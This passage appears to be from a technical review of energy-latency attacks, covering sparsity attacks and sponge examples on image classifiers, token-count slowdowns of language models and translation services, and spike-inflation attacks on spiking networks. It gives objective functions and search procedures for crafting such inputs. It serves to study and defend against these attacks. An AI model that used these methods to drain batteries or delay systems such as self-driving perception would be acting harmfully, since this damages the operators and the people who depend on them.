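| DenseNet-121 | 0.497 | 0.511 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.395 | 0.397 | 0.462 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.486 | 0.478 | 0.530 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.564 | 0.621 | 0.684 |

Flat images were the densest of the three in every network, by 10 to 20% compared with photographs. Noise was the least dense in all networks except DenseNet-201. The threshold explanation predicts this low density because neighbouring pixels in a noise image differ sharply and produce widely spread convolution outputs. When the spread is very wide, a small shift to the right still leaves roughly half of the values negative.

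### Why the effect is weaker in deeper layers

Even with the flat images, 29% of ResNet-18's activations were zero, as were more than half of DenseNet-161's. Shumailov and colleagues observed that their own optimised images increased density mostly in the first few layers. Müller and Quiring confirmed that the input has less influence on deeper layers.

Some zeros are hard to remove even in the first layer, because its kernels respond to different patterns. Suppose the layer contains the example kernel and its mirror image, with weights 1 and −1, and that both channels have a threshold of +0.1. An edge that gives 0.5 in one channel gives −0.5 in the other, and a flat area gives about zero in both, so no image can make both channels positive at the same position.

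In deeper layers, the attacker has only indirect control over the values that enter the convolution, and the example suggests why this control fades. After batch normalisation, all activations of the flat image were close to 0.2, the value of β, so the second layer's inputs depend much more on the network's parameters than on the image. The second layer multiplies these inputs by positive and negative weights and adds up the results from many channels. Its outputs will still be nearly the same at every position, so the groups stay narrow, but they need not be close to zero. The weights put the groups above the threshold in some channels and below it in others.

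A search for inputs that produce fewer zeros therefore cannot rely on flatness alone. Müller and Quiring do not claim that flat images are the worst case, and they expect stronger attacks to need more precise control over individual activations.

### Differences between tokens in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model has ReLU neurons, they are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The number of zeros can therefore change from one token to the next.

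The share of zeros also differs a lot between language models. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) profiled models that use ReLU or squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output and so has zeros in the same places. The average neuron was active for 1.48% of tokens in the sparsest model and 25.65% in the least sparse.

Cetin and colleagues counted the active neurons in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they had trained with a penalty on non-zero activations. Each of its feed-forward layers has 5,632 neurons. Over 1,048,576 tokens, fewer than 30 neurons per layer were active on average, or about 0.5%. But the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times that layer's average.

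Cetin and colleagues ranked tokens that appeared at least 64 times by the average number of neurons they activated. Four of the six lowest were pieces of web addresses: "doi", "nlm", "gov" and "nih". The other two were "doesn" and "couldn", which are almost always followed by an apostrophe or "'t". The six highest included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring". The researchers conclude that tokens activate more neurons when they carry more information and fewer when what follows is predictable. This is a plausible reading of the examples, but a list of twelve tokens doesn't test it.

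A token's position in the sequence also affects how many neurons it activates. The first few tokens activated far more than later ones, with the number falling quickly after the start. The researchers again attribute this to predictability, since the first tokens have little or no earlier text to provide context.

The number of active neurons also varied by layer. It was lowest in the first two layers, rose to a peak around the sixth, and then fell. In a version of the model trained without the penalty, the first few layers were also the least active, but the peak came around layer 13.

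The penalty lowers the average number of active neurons far more than it lowers the extremes. Without it, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer were active, so no token could activate more than about six times the average. With the penalty, the average fell to 29, so a token could activate up to 194 times the average. With the strongest penalty that Cetin and colleagues tried, the average was below one neuron per layer, yet a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred.

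### What an average over 4,096 tokens hides

The sparsity of Nemotron-H-8B looks very steady next to these figures. This NVIDIA language model has 8 billion parameters and uses squared ReLU. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured its feed-forward layers on 256 batches of web text and found an average sparsity of 92.73%, with 91.76% in the least sparse batch.

The difference is larger in density, and so in the work that remains. Average density was 7.27%, and the densest batch had 8.24%, 13% more than the average.

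Each of these batches was a single sequence of 4,096 tokens. Zhu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, all 24 feed-forward layers and all 21,504 neurons in each layer, so each batch's figure covers about 2.1 billion activations. One unusual token barely changes such an average. A token that activated every neuron in every layer would need almost 14 times as many neurons as an average token, but would raise the density of its batch by only 0.02 percentage points.

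If the densities of tokens varied independently, the average density of a batch of 4,096 tokens would have a standard deviation 64 times smaller than that of a single token, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. If the standard deviation for single tokens were 7 percentage points, about as large as the average density, the standard deviation for batches would be 0.11 points, and the densest of 256 batches would typically be about 0.3 points above the average. The actual gap was 0.97 points. Either single tokens vary more than assumed here, or tokens in the same text tend to be dense or sparse together.

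Averaging over layers also hides some of the variation, because different layers have their densest batches at different times. The table converts Zhu and colleagues' sparsity figures into densities for four of the layers.

| Layer | Average density | Densest batch | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 16% |
| 27 | 13.5% | 15.9% | 18% |
| 47 | 3.8% | 6.2% | 61% |
| 51 | 6.4% | 12.1% | 88% |
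| All feed-forward layers | 7.3% | 8.2% | 13% |

In layer 51, one batch had almost twice the usual density, even though each of these figures is still an average over 4,096 tokens.

The batch average was the right measure for Zhu and colleagues because they wanted to save memory during training, when the computer stores the activations of thousands of tokens at once and only the total matters. But a model answering a single user produces one token at a time. If the software skips inactive neurons, the delay before each new token depends on how many neurons that token activates, which can vary even when the batch average is steady.

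The 91.76% figure is the lowest value among 256 pieces of ordinary web text. Zhu and colleagues point out that inputs they did not test could give lower values.

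## Inputs crafted to remove zeros

Ordinary photographs differ in density by a few per cent, but an attacker can search for images that raise it much further. In a sparsity attack, the attacker changes an existing input so that the network produces fewer zeros but gives the same answer. An attacker who doesn't need to preserve the answer can build an image from scratch instead. Shumailov and colleagues use the term "sponge example" for any input made to maximise a network's energy use or running time, whether by removing zeros or in some other way.

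The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* presents the sparsity attack as a later and stealthier version of the sponge example. However, Krithivasan and colleagues submitted their paper on the sparsity attack in April 2020, about seven weeks before Shumailov and colleagues first posted theirs on sponge examples, which suggests that the two groups worked independently.

### Changing a photograph but not its label

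A single slow inference does little harm, so Krithivasan and colleagues assume that the attacker has to keep going for a long time, for example to drain a battery, and must avoid being noticed. They set three conditions for success:

1. Activation sparsity has to fall significantly.
2. The network has to give the changed image the same label as the original. Whether this label is correct doesn't matter.
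3. The change has to be too small for a person to see.

They drop the requirement that the changes be hard to see for systems where nobody looks at the images, such as self-driving cars. The attacker can then set each pixel to any valid value.

The limit on visible change is measured in L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The limit was 0.9 for the small networks and 0.8 for VGG16. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a distance of 0.9 spread evenly would change each value by about four of the 255 brightness steps. VGG16 normally takes images with about 150,000 values, so a distance of 0.8 spread evenly would change each by only about half a step.

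### A smooth count of non-zero activations

To find the right changes to an image, the attacker needs a score that shows whether each change helps. The number of non-zero activations does not work as a score for gradient descent, which relies on how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Activations of 0.001 and 5 each add one to the total, so most tiny changes to a pixel leave the total unchanged.

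Krithivasan and colleagues therefore replace the jump with a smooth curve, tanh(βa), where a is the activation and β sets how steep the curve is. The curve is 0 when the activation is 0 and approaches 1 as the activation grows. With β = 20, which they used for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, an activation of 0.01 contributes 0.20, one of 0.1 contributes 0.96 and one of 1 contributes almost exactly 1. Steeper curves removed more zeros until the effect levelled off.

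The attacker then looks for the image x that makes this function as small as possible:

L(x) = −(1/k) · Σ W_l · Σ tanh(β · a(x)) + c · CE(x)

The inner sum covers all activations entering layer l, the outer sum covers all layers, and k is the number of neurons. The weight W_l is the layer's share of the run time or energy on the target chip, so removing zeros counts for more in a layer that takes more time or energy. CE(x) is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the original label, and it grows quickly as that probability falls. The constant c sets how much the label matters compared with the zeros.

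The search goes like this:

1. Calculate the gradient of L for every pixel and add 0.9 times the previous search direction, which smooths out the path.
2. Move the image a fixed small distance in the direction that reduces L.
3. If the image has gone beyond the distance limit or the valid pixel range, bring it back.
4. Repeat 75 to 100 times, then check the label. If it has changed, start again with a larger c. If it hasn't, a smaller c may remove more zeros.

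In practice one round with c = 0.5 was enough. Up to four more rounds improved the result by only 2 to 3%.

A neuron already at zero adds no gradient to the search, because its total is negative and ReLU turns a slightly less negative total into the same zero. The gradient comes mostly from activations just above zero, where the tanh curve is steepest. Raising these probably also raises some neighbours that were just below zero, since one kernel produces similar totals at nearby positions. This fits measurements from the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, where the attack shifted the values before ReLU upward but they stayed small. Krithivasan and colleagues think the small values help preserve the label.

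An attacker can keep the label and still reduce sparsity by almost as much. On a network for handwritten digits, a search that ignored the label (c = 0) cut sparsity by a factor of 1.85, but accuracy fell by 70%. With c = 0.3, sparsity fell by a factor of 1.83 and accuracy did not drop.

### Slowdowns on simulated Cnvlutin and SparCE hardware

Krithivasan and colleagues attacked four networks: one for MNIST digits, two for CIFAR-10, and VGG16 for ImageNet. They ran the results through their simulator of Cnvlutin. The table gives the range across the four networks, with the average in brackets.

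| Measure | Change too small to see | Any change |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in sparsity | 1.16–1.52× (1.25×) | 1.55–1.82× (1.70×) |
| Rise in latency | 1.12–1.43× (1.19×) | 1.37–1.59× (1.48×) |
| Rise in energy-delay product | 1.18–1.67× (1.32×) | 1.51–1.99× (1.79×) |

The paper's abstract combines the two columns into ranges of 1.16 to 1.82 times for sparsity, 1.12 to 1.59 times for latency and 1.18 to 1.99 times for the energy-delay product. The upper ends of these ranges therefore require changes that a person could see.

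Dividing the energy-delay product by the latency gives the energy alone, which rose on average by about 11% with invisible changes and 21% with unlimited ones. Energy rose less than time, which suggests that part of the simulated chip's energy does not depend on zeros.

In the VGG16 example that matched the run-time formula, sparsity falls by a factor of 1.79, density rises from 0.525 to 0.735 and the chip takes 1.4 times as long. In the paper's driving scenario, the chip would then process 21 camera frames instead of 30 in 600 milliseconds, roughly the time in which a self-driving car should detect an obstacle. But a factor of 1.79 is above the range for invisible changes, so the attacker would have to alter the camera's images visibly. The search also took 20 minutes per VGG16 image on a graphics card, while the camera delivers a new scene many times a second. The attacker would therefore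 need to prepare images in advance and have a way to feed them into the car's computer.

Finding an attack image takes far longer than the delay it causes. In the driving example, the search takes 20 minutes, and the resulting image keeps the chip busy for about 9 milliseconds longer than an ordinary one. The attacker would have to send that image roughly 140,000 times before the total delay exceeded the search time. For the small networks, the search takes only 8 to 25 seconds per image.

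In these four networks, the least sparse attack images produced 1.58 to 1.78 times fewer zero activations than the least sparse ordinary images. A designer who plans only for the least sparse photograph in a test set would therefore underestimate the worst case.

On a simulated SparCE processor, the same attack multiplied latency by only 1.04 to 1.14 and the energy-delay product by 1.08 to 1.30. The latter factors are the squares of the latency factors, so energy must have risen by the same 4 to 14% as latency.

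### Sparsity attacks without access to the weights

Krithivasan and colleagues also attacked networks whose weights they treated as unknown. An attacker can't tell the number of zeros from a network's labels and confidence scores, so they have to search for images using a substitute network and hope that those images also work on the target.

When the researchers tested the images on three other CIFAR-10 networks, the fall in sparsity was only 10 to 12% smaller than when they attacked each network directly. But accuracy dropped by nearly 60%, because the images also changed the labels these networks assigned.

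To solve this, the researchers split the attack into two stages:

1. They run the search on the substitute network with c = 0, so that it only removes zeros.
2. They send the image to the target. If the label has changed, they use an existing method called ZOO to change it back. ZOO makes tiny changes to the pixels, watches how the confidence scores respond and estimates the gradient from that.

Restoring the label changed sparsity by at most 2%. Without a limit on visible changes, the complete attack reduced sparsity by 1.43 to 1.67 times, raised latency by 1.24 to 1.5 times and raised the energy-delay product by 1.35 to 1.62 times. The extra searching brought the time for a VGG16 image to 78 minutes.

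Substitute networks that were easy to attack directly also tended to produce images that worked better on other networks. The substitute for VGG16 was VGG19, a slightly deeper network of the same design, so that result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a target with an unfamiliar architecture.

### Evolving images from random noise

Shumailov and colleagues searched for the original sponge images without starting from photographs or trying to preserve a label. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes sponge examples as inputs that keep the predicted class, a description that fits the sparsity attack better than it fits those images.

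One of their two methods is a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of 1,000 random images over 1,000 rounds. In each round, the algorithm scores all the images, keeps the best 10% and combines pairs by taking some pixels from one image and the rest from the other. It then changes a few pixels at random. For the image experiments, the score was the energy use estimated from the zeros inside the network, so this version needs white-box access. A black-box attacker could use measured time or energy as the score.

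Noise produces very few activations, so when the program changed pixels all over the image, two dense parents often produced a child as sparse as pure noise. Shumailov and colleagues got better results by changing only 1% of the pixels and keeping images from at least 20 classes in the pool.

The other method uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation technique that follows the gradient. It maximises

Σ ‖a_l‖₂

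where a_l is the list of activations in layer l and ‖a_l‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score therefore measures how large the activations are, and only indirectly how many of them are non-zero.

The researchers tested both methods on seven ImageNet classifiers and estimated the energy use with their simulated chip. The table shows how much more energy the crafted inputs used than photographs, calculated from the paper's figures. The last column shows what the increase would be if skipping zeros saved no energy.

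| Network | Genetic algorithm | L-BFGS | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 19% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.5% | 2.2% | 19% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 32% |
| DenseNet-161 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 41% |
| DenseNet-201 | 2.1% | 1.2% | 34% |
| MobileNetV2 | −0.7% | 2.9% | 22% |

Shumailov and colleagues put the effect at 1 to 3%. On the ResNets, the genetic algorithm had a smaller effect than that, and on MobileNetV2 its images took less energy to process than photographs.

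Starting from noise is a disadvantage because ResNet-18 uses 4% less energy on noise than on photographs. L-BFGS raised energy use by more than 7% from this starting point, but over half of that increase only brought it up to the level for photographs.

The researchers also calculated an upper limit on density using interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take over all valid images. A neuron whose limits are both zero can never be active. For ResNet-18, the limit across the whole network was 0.981, and the L-BFGS images reached 0.896. For DenseNet-121, the limit was only 0.829, because about 17% of its values are zero for every image. The L-BFGS images reached 0.826, so no search could do much better. The ceilings in the table are too high for such a network, because they assume that every zero can disappear.

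### Where the 30-fold and 6,000-fold slowdowns come from

*Sponge Examples* is best known for much larger increases. Shumailov and colleagues increased the energy use and latency of language models by around 30 times, and the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service by up to 6,000 times. Both increases came from making the model process and produce more tokens, not from removing zeros.

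A language model's work depends on the number of tokens, which can vary widely between texts with the same number of characters. In the paper's example, the 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, or seven with one typing mistake. A 16-character string that alternates letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens. A strange input can also make a translation model produce a very long output, and the model runs once for every output token. In the Azure experiment, 50-character inputs led to translations thousands of characters long, and the response time rose from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

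The hardware results confirm that a loss of zeros was not the cause. For one English-to-German model, energy use rose 28-fold on an ordinary graphics card, which does not skip scattered zeros, and 31-fold on the simulated chip, which does. A loss of zeros also could not explain a 6,000-fold slowdown. The slowdown cannot exceed the speed-up that skipping zeros provides, so fewer than 1 in 6,000 activations would have to be nonzero on ordinary inputs.

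### Flat images and dense photographs

Müller and Quiring showed that an attacker can match the earlier image attacks without a search. One of their methods uses images of nearly even colour, which produce dense activations after batch normalisation. The pixels vary slightly at random, so the attacker can make as many different images as they want. A perfectly even grey would give the same image every time and be easy to detect.

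The other method uses real photographs. The attacker runs a large collection through a network and keeps those that produce the densest activations, in this case the top 100 of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Shumailov and colleagues had already suggested sending photographs from dense classes. In ResNet-18, "greenhouse" and "howler monkey" were among the densest classes, while "wing" and "spotlight" were among the sparsest.

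Müller and Quiring also wrote their own versions of the genetic and L-BFGS searches and tested all four methods on the same seven networks. The table gives the average density after ReLU. For comparison, ordinary photographs produce a density of 0.592 in ResNet-18.

| Network | Genetic algorithm | L-BFGS | 100 densest photographs | Flat images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
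| ResNet-50 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.462 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

Flat images produced the densest activations in three networks and came within 0.005 of the best method in another three. The searches had a clear advantage only in DenseNet-201. Real photographs did as well as L-BFGS or better in the ResNets and MobileNetV2, but did worse in the DenseNets.

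Optimizing an image took far longer than selecting a photograph or generating a flat image. The genetic algorithm took 25 to 106 minutes per image, and L-BFGS took 23 to 136 minutes. Ranking all 50,000 photographs took 1 to 13 minutes in total, or at most 8 seconds for each photograph kept. The time to generate a flat image rounded to zero.

The experiment is also an independent replication of the densities that Shumailov and colleagues reported. The repeated genetic search produced densities almost 4 percentage points higher than the original search on average. In ResNet-18, it reached 0.668 instead of 0.599. The method's weak original results therefore seem partly due to how the search was set up.

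A flat image contains nothing to recognise, so it has no correct label to preserve. A dense photograph gets its normal label from the network, so such photographs are the least conspicuous option for someone who submits their own images to a service. They are no use to someone who has to tamper with another person's pictures.

### Images that work on several networks

A blind attacker needs images that work on a network other than the one used to create them. This is fairly easy when the only aim is to increase density. Shumailov and colleagues found that sponge images made for one network increased density in all the others they tested except MobileNetV2. The sponge images produced higher density than random noise in every case.

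Müller and Quiring got the same result with flat images and dense photographs when they compared the density of these inputs with the average for photographs in the target network. They expected this because all seven networks contain the same sequence of batch normalisation and ReLU. The attacker doesn't need to know the best brightness for a flat image, because brightness hardly matters.

Crafted inputs are hard to transfer between networks only when the attacker also wants a particular label, as the nearly 60% drop in accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test shows. The image features that cause dense activations are broadly the same across networks, but the boundaries between classes differ.

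### Why the reported effects differ

One of the three studies reports a near doubling of the energy-delay product, another reports an energy increase of 1 to 3%, and the third gives no energy figures. Much of this difference comes from the choice of measure. To compare the attacks on a common scale, the table converts the published densities into the factor by which sparsity fell. A factor below 1 means sparsity rose.

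| Attack | Starts from | Aims for | Keeps label | Fall in sparsity | Simulated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity attack, invisible change | Photograph | Number of non-zeros | Yes | 1.16–1.52× | Latency up 12–43% |
| Sparsity attack, any change | Photograph | Number of non-zeros | Yes | 1.55–1.82× | Latency up 37–59% |
| Genetic algorithm (original) | Noise | Estimated energy | No | 0.98–1.07× | Energy up by at most 2.1% |
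| L-BFGS (original) | Noise | Size of activations | No | 1.04–1.28× | Energy up 1.2–3.6% |
| Flat images | Nothing | Even colour | No | 1.11–1.41× | Not simulated |

The sparsity attack did best even though it also had to keep the label, so the label cannot explain its lead. The aim of the search probably explains part of it. In the example layer at the start, the input (3, 1, 1) gave the activations 6, 0, 2 and 0, and the input (1, 3, 3) gave 2, 2, 0 and 4. The L-BFGS score is √40, or about 6.3, for (3, 1, 1) and √24, or about 4.9, for (1, 3, 3). L-BFGS would therefore rank (3, 1, 1) higher, although a machine that skips zeros does 50% more multiplications on (1, 3, 3). A smooth count gives 2 and 3, which ranks them correctly. *Energy-Latency Attacks* writes both groups' objectives as counts of non-zero activations, so this difference doesn't show.

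Flat images also provide direct evidence that L-BFGS missed denser images. They involve no optimisation, yet they were denser than the L-BFGS images in five of the seven networks.

The studies also used different networks. The layers that Krithivasan and colleagues list for their small networks include no batch normalisation or skip connections. These networks also have only a few layers, so an attacker may keep more control over the activations. Depth is a weaker explanation for VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers but still had its number of zeros reduced by a factor of 1.79. None of the three studies tested the smooth count on a ResNet or L-BFGS on VGG16, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the search method and how much from the network.

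According to *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Shapira and colleagues found in 2023 that object detectors, which locate things in an image, often run close to their highest density on ordinary scenes, leaving few zeros for an attack to remove. They therefore attacked a different step, in which the program compares all the candidate boxes and removes duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes.

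### How much of the cost depends on zeros

The simulated chips differ even more than the searches. If s is the share of a chip's energy that would disappear if all activations were zero, and d is the density after ReLU, then

energy with skipping / energy without skipping = 1 − s · (1 − d)

For photographs in ResNet-18, Shumailov and colleagues report an energy ratio of 0.871 at a density of 0.596, which gives s = 0.32. With this s, the formula gives a ratio of 0.899 for the L-BFGS images, the same as in the simulation, and 0.834 for noise, compared with 0.837 in the simulation. The formula therefore describes their chip well. Across the seven networks, s ranges from about 0.32 to 0.51.

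So an attacker cannot change about two thirds of the energy that ResNet-18 uses. The weights are a likely reason, because the simulator assigns high energy use to every DRAM access and the chip needs the same weights for every image. On the simulated Cnvlutin, by contrast, nearly all of VGG16's run time depended on density.

The next table shows how much more time or energy both kinds of chip use after three increases in density. Zeros affect 32% of that use in one kind and all of it in the other.

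| Increase in density | 32% depends on zeros | All of it depends on zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0.596 to 0.685 (L-BFGS, ResNet-18) | 3% | 15% |
| 0.592 to 0.710 (flat images, ResNet-18) | 4% | 20% |
| 0.525 to 0.735 (sparsity attack, VGG16) | 8% | 40% |

The top left and bottom right figures correspond to simulations in the two 2020 papers, and the others are estimates. Both changes are needed to go from 3% to 40%, but changing the chip makes the larger difference. On a chip where everything depends on zeros, the L-BFGS images would cause a 15% slowdown, not far below the 19% average that Krithivasan and colleagues report for invisible changes.

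The 1 to 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well sponge images remove zeros, and the factor of 1.99 is a poor guide to battery life. A flat image that takes no time to make could slow down a chip like Cnvlutin by up to a fifth, or make a chip dominated by memory traffic use 4% more energy.

### Measurements on physical hardware

None of the three studies ran its images on a physical chip that skips zeros. Krithivasan and colleagues simulated both Cnvlutin and SparCE. Müller and Quiring measured density and relied on its known relationship with energy.

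Shumailov and colleagues measured MobileNetV2's energy use on an ordinary Intel processor. They shuffled natural, random and sponge images together, waited about 30,000 images for the temperature to settle, and used a statistical test to compare the energy readings. Sponge images used 1.5% more energy, and about 100 measurements of each type were enough to tell the types apart. On a graphics card, the readings varied by more than 15%, which hid any effect.

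The 1.5% increase is hard to interpret. The paper reports it alongside an increase of more than 7% for the simulated chip, but its energy figures for MobileNetV2 show increases of 2.9% over photographs and 8.3% over noise. The 1.5% may therefore also be relative to noise, and if so, the increase over photographs would be smaller than 1.5%. The measurement also doesn't show that zero-skipping was responsible. An ordinary processor still carries out multiplications by zero, although these may switch fewer transistors and so use slightly less power.

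*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the restriction to special hardware still applies. It adds that most attack studies find inputs that take a lot of time or energy to process, but don't prove that no worse input exists. It also argues that a slower network does not necessarily make a system fail. A camera that needs a result every 50 milliseconds is unaffected if the network takes 28 milliseconds instead of 20, but one that needs a result every 25 milliseconds would miss every deadline.

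Recent work on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, comes closer to measuring energy use directly. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* attacks such networks with crafted inputs, but calculates energy figures for Intel's Loihi chip from the results instead of measuring them. *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) measured energy on physical hardware and found that it rose almost linearly with the network's activity (correlation above 0.95). However, it compared configurations of a robot's network, some with defences, and did not test inputs designed to use up energy.

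## Spiking networks, where energy follows activity

A spiking neural network divides each inference into many short time steps. In each step, a neuron either sends a pulse, called a spike, or stays silent, so its activations over time are a string of ones and zeros. Neuromorphic chips, which are modeled on the brain, do most of their work when a spike arrives. An attacker who makes the neurons fire more often therefore makes the chip use more energy.

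### How a neuron fires

Each neuron stores a value called the membrane potential. In the form that *Energy-Latency Attacks* gives, neuron i updates it in time step t as follows:

V_i(t) = α · V_i(t−1) + Σ W_ij · O_j(t)

The leak factor α, a number below 1, makes the old potential fade. O_j(t) is 1 if neuron j has just fired and 0 otherwise, so the receiving neuron only adds up the weights of the connections that carried a spike. If its potential exceeds a threshold γ, the neuron fires and subtracts γ from its potential.

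For example, take a neuron with a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and one incoming connection with a weight of 0.7. The table shows its potential, before any subtraction, for two inputs with three spikes each.

| Spikes arrive in steps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.92 | Never |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.18 | In step 2 |

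In the first row, the potential leaks away between spikes and never reaches the threshold of 1. In the second row, two back-to-back spikes push it over the threshold. An attacker can therefore make a neuron fire by moving spikes closer together, without adding any.

### From spikes to joules

Intel's research chip Loihi has 131,072 such neurons on 128 cores. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message to every core that holds a receiving neuron, and those cores pass the spike on to each connection. Each core stores the weights in its own memory. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) explains that the circuits run without a central clock, so they use no clock power when idle.

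The chip uses energy even when no neurons spike. Slides by Davies (2019) show that in every time step the cores update their neurons' state, check the thresholds and exchange messages to stay synchronised. The chip also draws static power.

The delivery of one spike across one connection is a synaptic operation, or SynOp. A neuron's fan-out is the number of connections that lead away from it, so

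SynOps(x) = Σ fan-out(n) · spikes(n, x)

where the sum covers all neurons n and x is the input. Intel's published figure for the first Loihi chip is 23.6 picojoules per SynOp. If the neuron in the example has a fan-out of 500, its one spike costs 11.8 nanojoules, and the input that leaves it silent costs nothing by this measure.

Physical measurements support the link between spikes and power. According to *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), Goswami and colleagues ran spiking networks on FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) and could infer the number of firing neurons from the power draw. An attacker with a power meter might therefore be able to search for inputs that use a lot of energy without knowing the network's weights.

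### SpikeAttack on still images

The three researchers who devised the 2020 sparsity attack and two colleagues extended the idea to spiking networks in 2022. They found that run time depended mainly on how often the hardware fetched weights and membrane potentials from memory, which it does when spikes arrive. Their method, SpikeAttack, searches for a small change to an image that maximises the total number of spikes, with a penalty for lowering the network's confidence in the original label.

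The researchers first had to convert the images, which came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, into spikes. They used rate coding, in which a brighter pixel fires more often. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, by Spyridon Raptis and Haralampos-G. Stratigopoulos of Sorbonne Université, reports about 1.7 to 2.5 times as many spikes, with more than about 95% of predictions unchanged. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* points out that the size of the effect depends on the coding, the firing threshold and the number of time steps.

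### One attack for each input

Spiking networks are most useful with sensors that produce spikes themselves. An event camera, for instance, reports only the pixels whose brightness changes. Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three networks for this kind of data:

- NMNIST contains handwritten digits filmed by an event camera, with 300 time steps per recording.
- SHD contains spoken digits, converted into spikes by a software model of the inner ear, with 250 time steps.
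- IBM DVS Gesture contains hand gestures filmed by an event camera, with 1,450 time steps.

Their attacker knows the weights but cannot change them. An attack succeeds if the prediction stays the same, the number of SynOps rises substantially, and the network does not take noticeably longer to settle on its answer.

SpikeAttack cannot handle these inputs directly. It adds small fractions to pixel values, whereas an event either happens or does not, and rounding the fractions back to 0 or 1 would destroy the gradient that guides the search. Raptis and Stratigopoulos instead give every position in the input an adjustable score for whether to flip it, that is, to add an event or delete one. The network always receives a true binary input, but the program calculates gradients as if flips could happen gradually. It then adjusts the scores to minimise

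L = w₁ · Var(x₀ − x) + w₂ · Σ max(0, T − spikes(n, x)) + w₃ / (z + 10⁻⁷)

The first term keeps the number of flips low by penalising the variance of the difference between the original input x₀ and the changed input x. The second adds up how far each neuron is from firing in all T time steps. In the third, z is the number of spikes from the output neuron for the original prediction, so the search keeps strengthening that prediction. The weights w₁ to w₃ differ between datasets.

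The table shows the results for the full test sets. The search time is the average time to find the best input on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card.

| Dataset | SynOps | Spikes | Predictions kept | Positions flipped | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 1.50× | 1.87× | 99.5% | 5,494 (0.8%) | 4.6 s |
| SHD | 1.61× | 1.80× | 99.9% | 2,167 (1.2%) | 1.1 s |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 2.60× | 2.46× | 98.5% | 54,569 (0.1%) | 241 s |

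Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The networks reached their final answers earlier for NMNIST and SHD, by about 10% of the recording's length, and later for the gestures, by 0.4%.

On NMNIST, spikes rose by 87% but SynOps by only 50%, so the extra spikes must have come largely from neurons with few outgoing connections. The search counts all spikes equally. It might raise energy use further if it weighted each neuron by its number of outgoing connections, as Krithivasan and colleagues weighted layers by how much computation they required in the 2020 attack.

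The small percentages of flipped positions make the changes look subtler than they are. Nearly all positions in an event recording are empty, so flipping 0.8% of them could add many events relative to the number already there.

The search time is a greater obstacle, because the attacker would have to intercept the sensor's data before it reaches the network and spend four minutes searching for changes to a gesture that lasts 1.45 seconds. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore treat this attack as an upper bound on what a changed input can achieve, though a better search could exceed it.

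### One pattern for every input

In their second attack, the attacker prepares a single pattern of flips in advance and applies it to every input, so the attack needs no search while the device is running.

To build the pattern, the program takes ten training examples per class and calculates how strongly each input position would affect the number of spikes. It averages these gradients over all the examples and selects, partly at random, the positions where a flip is expected to add the most spikes. This takes about a minute. The calculation leaves out the predictions, because a flip that makes the right answer more likely for one example may make it less likely for another.

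| Dataset | SynOps | Predictions kept | Accuracy | Positions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 1.19× | 91% | 98.2% → 90.2% | 2,936 |
| SHD | 1.24× | 73% | 76.15% → 65.8% | 304 |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 1.09× | 89% | 86.7% → 81.1% | 30,465 |

The fixed pattern is much weaker than the per-input attack. Raptis and Stratigopoulos write that it delivers 43 to 74% of the per-input attack's "spike inflation", but they divide one total spike count by the other, so their figures include spikes that occur without any attack. The fixed pattern causes 45% as many additional spikes as the per-input attack on NMNIST, 41% as many on SHD and about 3% as many on the gestures.

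It is also easier to notice, because accuracy falls by 5.6 to 10.35 percentage points and, on NMNIST, the network takes about 42 more time steps, or 14% of the recording, to settle on its answer. These effects are hard to reconcile with the paper's own conditions for a successful attack.

The paper does not compare the pattern with the same number of random flips. Extra events will probably cause some extra spikes wherever they land, so it is unclear how much the gradient calculation contributes.

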